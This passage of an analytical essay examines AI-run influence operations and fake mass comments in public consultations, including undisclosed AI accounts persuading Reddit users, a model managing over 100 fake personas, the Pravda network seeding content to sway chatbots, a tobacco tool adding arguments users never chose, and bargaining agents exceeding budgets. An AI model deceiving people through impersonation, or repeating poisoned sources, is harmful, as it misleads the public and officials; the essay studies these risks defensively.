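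The argument rests partly on evidence and partly on forecasts. There is good evidence that AI accounts can pass as people. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich ran semi-automated accounts, without members' knowledge, on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Over four months the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and nobody raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

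The people who started these discussions said that the AI comments had changed their minds in 17% to 18% of cases, or 9% when the model imitated the forum's usual style, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments. The gap may overstate the AI's advantage. The researchers dropped more than half the posts because they were later deleted, and each AI comment was selected from 16 drafts. Visitors to this forum have also asked to be persuaded. The main limitation here is that each post received only one AI comment, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of ten AI accounts agreeing with each other.

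Experiments also support the claim that people mistake false agreement for real agreement, though one persistent voice is sometimes nearly as effective as several. The claim that thousands of agents can coordinate themselves, run enormous numbers of small tests and gradually shift a community's norms is a forecast. The final consequences that Schroeder and colleagues describe, such as coordinated doubts about election authorities making it acceptable to postpone a vote, are also forecasts. They call these pathways "conditional claims" and say that platform design and commercial incentives will affect whether they happen.

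Their article also describes a reaction that could limit the method. Once people believe that much of what they read online is artificial, they may retreat to private groups or trust only verified accounts, professional journalists and celebrities. The company's invented residents would then lose most of their influence, but so would real residents without a following. Influence would depend less on spending or on how many people hold a view, and more on already being well known.

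Schroeder and colleagues doubt that residents could answer with swarms of their own, because people with honest aims will not impersonate others and because platforms reward the outrage that manipulators are willing to use. Having as many agents as the manipulators would not remove this disadvantage.

### Operations that investigators have found

In 2016, before modern language models, the Russian Internet Research Agency used human staff to run fake accounts on Twitter. This is one of the few influence operations whose effects researchers have measured. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

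Schroeder and colleagues use this case to show how cost and the pace of work limited human operators, and they expect AI to remove those limits. But if nearly all the posts go to the same small group of readers, ten times as many posts may just reach those readers ten times as often. Agents would also have to find new audiences, an ability that Schroeder and colleagues predict.

Operators have since begun using AI to run the accounts as well as to write for them. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used Claude to manage more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The model decided when each account should comment, like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator cared more about keeping the accounts active for a long time than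 about sudden popularity.

In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a smaller network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that used AI-generated material to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli government agency or one of its contractors was the most likely operator. Real users mostly ignored the accounts, although a few posts got tens of thousands of views, perhaps because the operator had paid to promote them.

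Tens of thousands of views is a modest audience. At the $50 per thousand views that American campaign practitioners reported paying, 50,000 views of an advertisement would cost $2,500. Neither operator's spending is public, so it is unknown whether their fake accounts cost less than that. These cases also can't be used to estimate the returns exponent *r*, which requires figures for both spending and influence.

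Some apparent speakers seem to address language models rather than people. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They appear to exist so that programs that collect training text for language models will find the same stories in many places. The operation fails by the usual measure of reach, but its operators would judge it by what AI models later tell their users.

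*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that agents based on language models picked up wording from their feeds. Spreading a message across several sources gave it no reliable advantage when the number of exposures was held equal, which resembles Pillai and Fazio's result for human readers. But this finding concerns what agents read while they are running, whereas the Pravda network seems to be aimed at training.

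### Sellers of fake accounts and owners of many agents

The company would not have to build its own network. Schroeder and colleagues describe private sellers who offer everything from extra likes to complete influence campaigns at very low prices. Some sell phone verification, which most platforms require before they open an account. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked verification prices for a year and published the results in December 2025. Verifying one fake account cost an average of 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

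At 26 cents per identity, the earlier calculation with *r* = 0.5 would give the company 81% of the influence, compared with 69% at $1. A convincing fake neighbour would cost more, and some people in a small town would notice that they had never met her. Bought likes and followers are easier to pass off as real, since nobody expects to know who is behind them, and they may still make an opinion look popular.

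On a network built for AI agents, one person can run many accounts without deceiving anyone. Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post and people are only supposed to watch, opened in January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found the site's database exposed and counted about 17,000 human owners, who had an average of 88 agents each.

The distribution behind this average is probably very uneven. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register accounts, and a Wiz researcher reported using a single agent to register 500,000 of them. If the total included all of those, one person accounted for a third of the site's apparent population. The site also had no way to check whether an AI or a person with a simple script was running an account.

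Moltbook clearly shows how far the number of agents can exceed the number of people when accounts are free. It is much weaker evidence about influence, because a registered account may never post. A journalist who used the 1.5 million figure to measure interest in the site would have overestimated it by a factor of 88, even if no agent had argued for anything.

### What detection misses

Investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones. They generally look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would, and a well-run swarm varies its language and timing to avoid this. AI companies can see only what happens on their own systems, so their reports miss operators who download an open model and run it themselves.

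An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose there are 80 clumsy operations and 20 skilful ones, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only one in twenty of the skilful ones. They would catch 40 clumsy operations and one skilful one, so almost 98% of the operations in their reports would be clumsy, compared with 80% of all operations. The low engagement in published cases is therefore a poor guide to what the best operators achieve. In the Reddit experiment, the accounts won over far more people than the typical member did and nobody complained about AI, which confirms that operations can go undetected.

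There is also a bias in the other direction, because an operation that reached millions of people would draw attention from journalists, rivals and platform staff, and would be harder to hide than one that nobody read. The lack of a well-documented case in which fake AI accounts alone changed a large public's opinion is therefore some evidence that such successes are rare. It is weaker evidence about a town of 200,000 adults, where a few hundred comments could dominate a local discussion without anyone outside noticing.

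Even accurate figures for reach would not show how much influence an operation had. Some views of a post come from other fake accounts, and many come from people who already agree with it. Interaction counts also leave out anyone who reads ten comments in favour of night deliveries, says nothing, and concludes that the neighbours must want them. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar communities with and without the accounts, and ask people both what they think and what they believe their neighbours think.

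## Mass comments in public consultations: documented cases

In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal and invites anyone to respond before it decides. US federal agencies have to do this for most new regulations, and many other governments do it for important ones. People usually respond through a web form or by email, and officials rarely check who they are. This would suit the logistics company well, because council staff have to deal with whatever arrives, so the company wouldn't have to find or pay for an audience as it would with an advertisement.

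### Why officials look at the count

Marcum and Paine (2026), two former federal officials who read and answered public comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. Agencies must, however, respond to every substantive argument before issuing a final rule (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*). Ten thousand copies of one letter therefore raise only one argument to answer, but an agency would have far more work if each letter raised a different one. Language models are good at producing that variety. The law gives this approach more scope than repetition, though none of the campaigns described below clearly used it.

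Officials pay attention to the count anyway, because writing to the government takes effort and people who make the effort probably care. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the system depends on "some friction, some effort", and that if AI removes the effort, a mayor can no longer tell what matters to the public. Elected officials also know that people who write may vote. In US federal rulemaking, members of Congress are more likely to be involved when a rule draws a large comment campaign, and the side with more allies in Congress wins more often. That doesn't prove that the comments help, since a controversial rule would attract both comments and politicians.

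Very large responses stand out because most consultations receive few comments. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 federal rulemaking dockets (a docket is the public file on a proposal), an average of about 317 each, but a small number of dockets with very large responses account for much of the total. Agencies published 46,000 comments a year between 2000 and 2007, 279,000 a year between 2008 and 2015, and about 1.5 million a year between 2016 and 2025. The growth therefore began long before language models could write a usable letter.

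A high count alone doesn't show manipulation, because people also respond in large numbers when a proposal affects their daily lives. A writer in The Critic, defending the 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on vape taxes, notes that 4.6 million people answered the EU's 2018 consultation on daylight saving time.

### Whose names are on the comments

A campaign that wants thousands of comments under different names can invent people, use real people's names without their consent, or write comments for willing people to send. Invented and stolen names both inflate the count of people who hold the view. A stolen name also attributes an opinion to someone who may hold the opposite one, and it is harder to catch because the name and address will match a real resident. A willing person who sends a letter written by software is real and chose to send it, but the letter may express the sponsor's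 opinion rather than that person's.

In the largest known case, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without permission. A 19-year-old college student had used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names, in favour of net neutrality.

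The industry's campaign paid roughly 50 cents for each fake comment, while the student, working alone, matched most of its output. The contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters but mostly fabricated their consent, so a sponsor can receive fake comments even when it pays for genuine ones. Three of the firms paid $615,000 in penalties in 2023. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies That Helped Telecom* (2023) criticizes the announcement for not naming the broadband companies that had hired the firms.

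The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules, but there is little reason to think the fake comments caused the repeal. They came in similar numbers from both sides, and the agency had proposed the repeal before any of them arrived.

### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules to encourage a switch from gas to electric furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would have charged manufacturers between $50 and $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

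The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote, while most items on its agenda attract only a handful of comments. Public records show that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, has publicly taken credit for it. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas). That connection does not show that SoCalGas paid for the campaign, and Klink did not answer questions about who paid or how much.

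The district's staff became suspicious and contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but five replies are weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who had not written their emails could be between about 15% and 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who discovers an email they never wrote has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending one.

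Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes other oddities. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages from different people came from the same CiviClick address, although a platform that forwards letters for its users might produce that pattern without any fraud.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. GovTech's headline calls them AI-generated, but the article says that AI's role is not clear. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe. The district never concluded that AI had written the emails.

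Clevinger says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, about 4% sent a message. That is much higher than the response rate to the Meta advertisement for a chatbot, but people on a list of advocates are presumably keener than strangers, and sending a ready-made email takes less time than a conversation. Klink says the campaign told people about the costs of the rules and made it easy to contact the board.

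### Did the emails decide the vote?

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. One changed vote would have produced a tie, and two would have passed the rules, so even a modest effect on the board could have changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the outcome. Klink said in a sponsored article that they made a "massive difference in turning the tide". Both opinions deserve some caution because Klink, a consultant, has services to sell, and agency staff had spent nearly two years on the rejected rules.

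Board members gave other reasons in public. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* quotes Janet Nguyen, who voted against the rules, as objecting that they did not target refineries or ports but "target people". Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, worried about Californians who were "really struggling now". Members also questioned whether the electricity grid could cope. After the vote, the board agreed 7 to 4 to consider less strict alternatives.

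The board faced plenty of other pressure too. A coalition that included SoCalGas had persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the rules, and several board members were themselves mayors, council members or county supervisors. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board approved the rules. More than 200 people spoke for and against them at the meeting.

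The emails could still have convinced board members that many voters shared the concern about cost. But even if all 20,000 were genuine, their senders made up only about 0.1% of the district's population. The campaign had also selected whom to contact, so the total depended more on its mailing list than on public opinion in Los Angeles.

Environmental and health groups asked the state's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. Neither office had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported after the board's March 2026 meeting. The district has been considering whether to require human verification for future comments.

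Other campaigns have drawn similar complaints. CiviClick also helped to produce emails supporting a gas pipeline in North Carolina. Two county commissioners who replied to such emails learned that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that opposed air-quality rules and had come through Speak4, another firm that advertises AI tools. Nobody has shown that AI wrote those comments either.

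### Ninety thousand ticks against vape restrictions

The clearest case of automation comes from the UK, where the government consulted in late 2023 on creating a "smokefree generation" and reducing vaping by young people. The Department of Health and Social Care received 118,756 responses and judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them. It excluded these and analysed the other 27,921. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the fraudulent responses contained data that nobody could have submitted by filling in the form normally. Many were duplicates, sent in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses.

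Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath used a freedom of information request to find out what the excluded responses contained. Their study appeared in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes it in detail. None of the fraudulent responses contained written text. All but two answered just three multiple-choice questions, and of those, more than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

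If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Among the responses it kept, 79.6% supported them and 18% did not.

A consultation that counts responses has *r* = 0 in the contest formula, the value at which identity splitting is most effective. The sender here supplied 76% of all responses but could have reversed the majority with far fewer. Assuming everyone whose response the department kept had answered the question about disposable vapes, supporters outnumbered opponents by about 17,200, so slightly more than that many false responses would have been enough. Sending five times as many from a few addresses made the campaign easier to spot without changing which side appeared to be ahead.

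Several headlines attributed the responses to AI, including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, and the *Guardian* also described an attempt to use AI. Maani and Gilmore did not say what technology the sender had used. A simple script of the kind programmers could have written decades ago can tick three boxes 90,000 times. The case is good evidence that automation can swamp a consultation, but it is not evidence about agents that reason or write.

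The sender is unknown. Maani and Gilmore say the pattern suggests coordination and resembles earlier tobacco industry campaigns, but that the information they received cannot identify a source or sponsor. The government's report gives some reason to doubt that the tobacco industry as a whole was responsible. The consultation required respondents to declare links to the industry, and 64% of those who declared one and answered the question supported restrictions on disposable vapes. This is weak evidence about any particular company, or about vape sellers, whom the form did not ask to identify themselves.

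The researchers could not check the department's classification either, because the department refused to release the technical data behind it. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the excluded responses were false. The description of duplicates and internet addresses makes that likely, but another official could misuse the power to discard three quarters of the responses without showing the evidence.

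The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the attempt the first documented case in a formal public health consultation. It may be the first in a peer-reviewed study, but people had reported similar floods of comments before. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* describes a US consultation on vape flavours that received more than 525,000 comments. Some were suspicious because they repeated the same phrases, and these were usually anonymous.

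Even the responses that the UK department kept were not a representative sample of the public. People in the south-west made up 16% of individual respondents in England but 10% of its population, and few people over 75 took part. A count of genuine responses measures how many people chose to respond, so a government that wants to estimate how many people hold a view would do better to survey randomly chosen people.

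### A large number with no comments behind it

In 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule on federal grants that would have political appointees review research awards before agencies made them. News outlets reported that the office had received about 500,000 comments, but the true figure was probably close to the roughly 50,000 comments it had published.

*No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, a blog post by presentofcoding (2026), explains how the federal website's totals came to include comments that nobody wrote. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, and the website added that number to the count without checking it. To demonstrate this, the bloggers submitted one attachment to an unrelated proposal with 310 comments and claimed to speak for 999,999 people. The next day the website showed more than a million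 comments.

The field had a legitimate use, since an association might submit one letter for all its members. A reader who had audited attachments from 2005 to 2020 replied that established organisations had not inflated their numbers, presumably because they did not want the agencies they were lobbying to catch them lying. The government has since closed the loophole. Nobody has shown who entered the large numbers on the grants proposal, or whether they meant to mislead.

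The error was easy to make. On 13 July, three days before the bloggers ran their test, Marcum and Haddad wrote that the office had received more than 200,000 comments that it had not yet published.

Marcum and Haddad used a language model to classify the roughly 51,000 comments that the office had published, and found that 94% opposed the rule. About one in eight opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, whereas about 2,500 of the roughly 2,900 supporting comments came from a single campaign. Excluding form letters reduces support from 6% to about 1%.

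That analysis also shows how AI can help the reader. The councillor who could manage only 100 letters a week had to ignore the rest. A model can read every letter, group those that make the same argument, and show her the one that raises something new. This makes repetition less useful to a campaign, because 2,500 copies become a single entry with a count, although the count doesn't show whether 2,500 different people sent them.

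### Philip Morris and its customers

The best evidence of a language model being used in a consultation comes from a campaign in which real people submitted the comments. In 2026 the European Commission invited comments on its plans to revise the EU's tobacco laws and received more than 80,000 in a month, whereas 97% of its consultations of this kind attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative programme Pointer examined about 65,000 of the comments.

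They found that many of the responses had come from a tool belonging to the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops carried the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code that people could scan with their phones. Users answered questions about whether they smoked, which products they used and what mattered to them. The tool then generated a response in the first person for them to send to the Commission.

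According to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s* (2026), 11 of the 12 "important aspects" that users of the tool could select produced arguments against stricter rules. The tool also added arguments that users had not selected, for example that stricter rules could backfire. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, reports that the investigators found at least 50 cases of this.

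The investigators ran the responses through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed about 35% of responses across the 15 countries they studied as entirely AI-written, and 71% of 786 responses in the Netherlands. These figures do not measure how many responses came from Philip Morris's tool, because a response that a smoker wrote with an ordinary chatbot would also be classed as AI-written. The investigators linked 370 of the Dutch responses, a little under half, to the company's tool with high confidence. Only six of the 370 supported tighter regulation.

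Philip Morris told Gore-Langton (2026, *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*) that it had used standard AI settings to make the texts readable. It denied steering anyone and called the campaign "a legitimate contribution" to the democratic process. The Commission condemned the alleged attempt to steer responses and said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the comments.

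This closely resembles what Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda, and their question about whose opinion it expresses applies here. Many customers of a heated tobacco company presumably do oppose tighter rules on the product. Most people find it hard to write to the European Commission, and a tool that helps them could bring in citizens officials rarely hear from. The result would have been much easier to defend if the company had offered as many arguments for regulation as against it.

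The added arguments are harder to excuse. If a customer tells the tool only that she is worried about prices, and it writes in her letter that alternative nicotine products are less harmful, the Commission counts her as holding an opinion about health that she never expressed. She could have deleted the sentence, but someone who scanned a poster in a shop may not have read that far. An identity check would not detect this, because she is a real person and sent the letter herself.

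### Whether legislators answer machine-written letters

Consultation cases cannot show how officials would have reacted to the same letter from a different writer. To test whether the writer matters, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 US state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, wrote the others. The reply rate for the machine-written emails was lower by less than two percentage points.

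Legislators' offices treated letters written by a now very old model almost like any others. Current models write much better, so officials are unlikely to spot machine-written letters by their clumsy style.

The experiment measured replies, which are a weak sign of influence because an office can reply politely to a letter that changed nothing. It also didn't test the effect of thousands of letters arriving at once, since each legislator received only a handful. To measure the effect of volume, researchers would have to send some offices many more letters than others and compare how the legislators voted. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve this, because it would mislead officials about public opinion on a large scale.

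Replying at least gives the supposed sender a chance to object, which is how the commissioners in North Carolina discovered their problem. Answering every letter personally would be a useful check, and AI may make it practical. But only 3% of the people the Southern California district contacted wrote back.

### Where volume had a chance

| Consultation | First impression | After investigation |
|---|---|---|
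| Net neutrality, 2017 | More than 22 million comments | About 4 million of them genuine |
| UK vapes, 2023 | 81.3% against restrictions | 79.6% in favour |
| Gas heaters, 2025 | More than 20,000 emails against the rules | Number of genuine emails unknown |
| US grants, 2026 | About 500,000 comments | Probably closer to 50,000 |
| EU tobacco, 2026 | More than 80,000 responses | About a third of those analysed written entirely by AI |

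Southern California is the only one of these cases where a large number of suspicious comments could plausibly have changed a decision. The district accepted emails without verifying who had sent them, and received five replies when it later checked. In the UK, the department found and removed the false responses, and the restrictions went ahead. Mass comments seem to have influenced the decision, if they did at all, where nobody could establish who had sent them.

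The comparison is suggestive at best. The UK government had proposed the restrictions itself, so it had a strong reason to look closely at a mass of opposing responses. It might have looked less closely at 90,000 responses that agreed with it. The Californian board was divided, and several powerful groups were pressing it to vote no. A list of known cases also leaves out any campaign that was small or varied enough to go unnoticed.

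None of these cases supports the idea that influence rises in proportion to computing power. The UK sender needed hardly any, and the person who inflated a federal count only had to enter a number in a box. Where officials count comments without checking names, a rich company has little advantage over a student willing to cheat. Money matters more when the names have to belong to real people who agree to take part. CiviClick had a database of advocates and says it contacted half a million of them, while Philip Morris could reach its customers through posters in the shops where they buy tobacco. Better identity checks would stop the student, but a company could still pay for access to people willing to send what its software writes.

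## Whether one assistant per person can match many agents

In most of the experiments and consultations described so far, people faced AI systems without having one of their own. If everybody had a capable assistant, it could screen out mass messaging, bargain for its user, and speak to officials when the user lacks the time. A company with five thousand agents might then have much less of an advantage.

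### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is the fullest statement of this hope. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote it in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict with a private deal if bargaining were cheap. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier thinks AI agents could remove most of this cost.

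One of his examples resembles the dispute over night deliveries. A child with asthma lives on a street, and the family's agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to use it. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then either pays or takes the other route. This might suit a town better than a ban, because trucks could use the streets where residents mind least and pay those residents for the disturbance.

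Krier also expects agents to make large groups easy to organise. He imagines 10,000 people living near a factory, whose personal agents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting the factory's emissions. In the contest model, pooling money helped the residents when returns were increasing, but someone had to organise it.

Krier suggests that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who cannot afford one, much as public defenders represent poor defendants. He expects the cost to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The phone comparison holds for the quality of agents but not for their number, because a billionaire who gains nothing from carrying a thousand phones might gain a good deal from running a thousand agents.

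### Wealth and the starting position

Giving people equal assistants doesn't make them equal in a bargain over money. Krier accepts this and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. He also accepts that somebody has to decide who holds the right in the first place.

Suppose night deliveries are worth $5 million to the logistics company. Each of the 100,000 residents would want $100 to give up quiet nights, but could afford to pay only $20 for them. If the law gives residents a right to quiet, the company would have to pay them $10 million, so it doesn't run lorries at night. If the law allows night deliveries, the residents can raise only $2 million to stop them, so the company turns them down. The outcome depends on which side the law favours at the start, even though bargaining is free and everyone has a perfect assistant.

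Krier proposes starting from existing rights and letting democratic politics change them. But that gives the company a reason to spend on influencing politics, and the assistants were supposed to make the political contest less important.

He also distinguishes negotiations that depend on willingness to pay from negotiations in which everyone has an equal vote. Whoever chooses between them decides whether money or the number of people counts. He puts neighbourhood character in the second group, but when he discusses a developer who wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, he calls it "a simple matter of economics" and has the developer find a price that every homeowner will accept.

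A single homeowner could hold up that deal by demanding a very high payment. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which owners privately enter the least they would accept, software turns the figures into one offer, and everyone receives the same payment. He argues that exaggeration would then be pointless, but that is doubtful if every owner has to agree. Suppose 499 owners would each accept $1,000 and one would accept $20,000. Their losses add up to $519,000, but an equal payment that satisfies everyone would cost the developer $10 million. Because the highest figure determines what all 500 owners are paid, the owner who enters it can gain by exaggerating.

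Krier would also charge a regular tax on the price each owner claims, which makes exaggerating expensive. The tax would also be a burden on a poor owner who claims a high price honestly, because they really do care that much about the street.

A reader's comment below the essay says that some of the effort in bargaining is useful because it shows what people want, the same point Christopher Cabaldon made about public consultations. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to understand. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

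### Screening messages and reading the web

Assistants that read residents' messages first could discard bulk mail and decline unwanted conversations. If they let through one in ten of the company's messages, the company would have to send ten times as many to reach the same number of people, and its exposure cost would rise tenfold wherever it pays per message. Assistants can also help during a conversation. In the experiment where a second model warned people about manipulation, the warnings cut the success rate by more than half.

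But a resident will also ask the assistant questions, and it will answer them by searching the web, where anyone can publish. The Pravda network is the best-studied attempt to exploit this. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the network published about 3.6 million articles. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of answers.

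*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The audit, run from Britain and Switzerland, put 13 questions to four chatbots and repeated them to allow for chance. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims. Another 2025 audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), found that almost a fifth of answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but a chatbot can cite a source to contradict it.

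Newer audits disagree just as much. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

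| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Only topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |
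| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

The choice of questions explains much of the difference. GDI asked only about data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, and got by far the highest rate. In the 2025 audit, chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, almost all to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The audit concludes that the chatbots used those sites because they could find little else, and that flooding had not corrupted the models in general.

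Even NewsGuard has helped produce more reassuring results. It worked with the American broadcaster NPR to test how chatbots and search engines handle falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

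These findings are fairly encouraging for a national campaign, since a propagandist writing about Ukraine has to compete with the world's press. A local dispute is much more like a data void. A planning application might get two stories in a local newspaper and a page on the council's website, and a developer's agents could publish fifty articles about it in an afternoon. The GDI result is therefore the best available guide to how a resident's assistant would treat those articles. It is an imperfect guide because GDI chose false or contested claims, and a developer may not need to lie.

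Blocking known propaganda sites would not help much here. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed. A blocklist would also miss websites that a developer set up last week.

A more promising defence is for the assistant to work out where a claim came from. GDI asked assistants whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude reported the claim but added that every report it could find came from Russian state media quoting the same ministry. Most readers in the experiments on Japan's economy did not allow for a shared source in this way. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, with answers ranging from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. When Claude repeated a contested claim, it flagged or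 contradicted the claim in 60% of answers, compared with 20% for Mistral, so a resident's protection depends a good deal on which assistant she has.

### One model with many users

A company needs 500 conversations to persuade 500 residents separately. If the residents all use the same model, the company may only need to get misleading claims into that model's answers once to reach everyone who asks about the subject. The potential audience is large. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, cites 2025 surveys in which about one American in ten got news from chatbots and 72% of respondents used Google's AI summaries, the kind of product that did worse in NPR's test.

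The residents' assistants would also make the same mistakes, because they run on the same model. A resident who checked an answer with her neighbour would hear it again and might feel more confident. Five hundred assistants may therefore provide no more independent advice than one.

Influence can enter during training as well as through web searches. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, link government control of the media to models' answers about politics. In two of their audits, commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. They conclude that states and powerful institutions now have more reason to control the media, because doing so may shape the models too. Messing, who worked on the study, later found that newer models were better at completing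 phrases from state media than the models in the original tests. This shows that the newer models have memorised more of the text, which does not necessarily mean that their answers reflect its views more.

A logistics company doesn't control a national press, so it would have to rely on filling the search results. Governments and very large organisations have more to gain from this route than an ordinary rich buyer.

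Having many people use the same model also helps the defence, because a developer who corrects the model corrects it for all of them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer removed the Pravda network and other domains sanctioned under EU law from its training data, which no single user could have done. But residents then rely on the companies that make their assistants to notice the problem, and those companies are more likely to notice a Russian network than a campaign about one warehouse.

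### Agents that bargain for people

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested bargaining more directly in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where nine models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to get the lowest price, while the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and tried to protect its profit. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

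Two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargained with each other to set a baseline price. Replacing the seller with a weaker model cut that price by 7% to 14%, while replacing the buyer with one raised it by only 1% to 2%. Within one family of models, larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

Weak agents also broke their instructions. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Many agents bargained less hard when their budgets were larger, and some revealed their budget early and then paid more than the retail price. These models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, but cheap agents could still do worse than expensive ones.

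Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated without further human help and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of those runs each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

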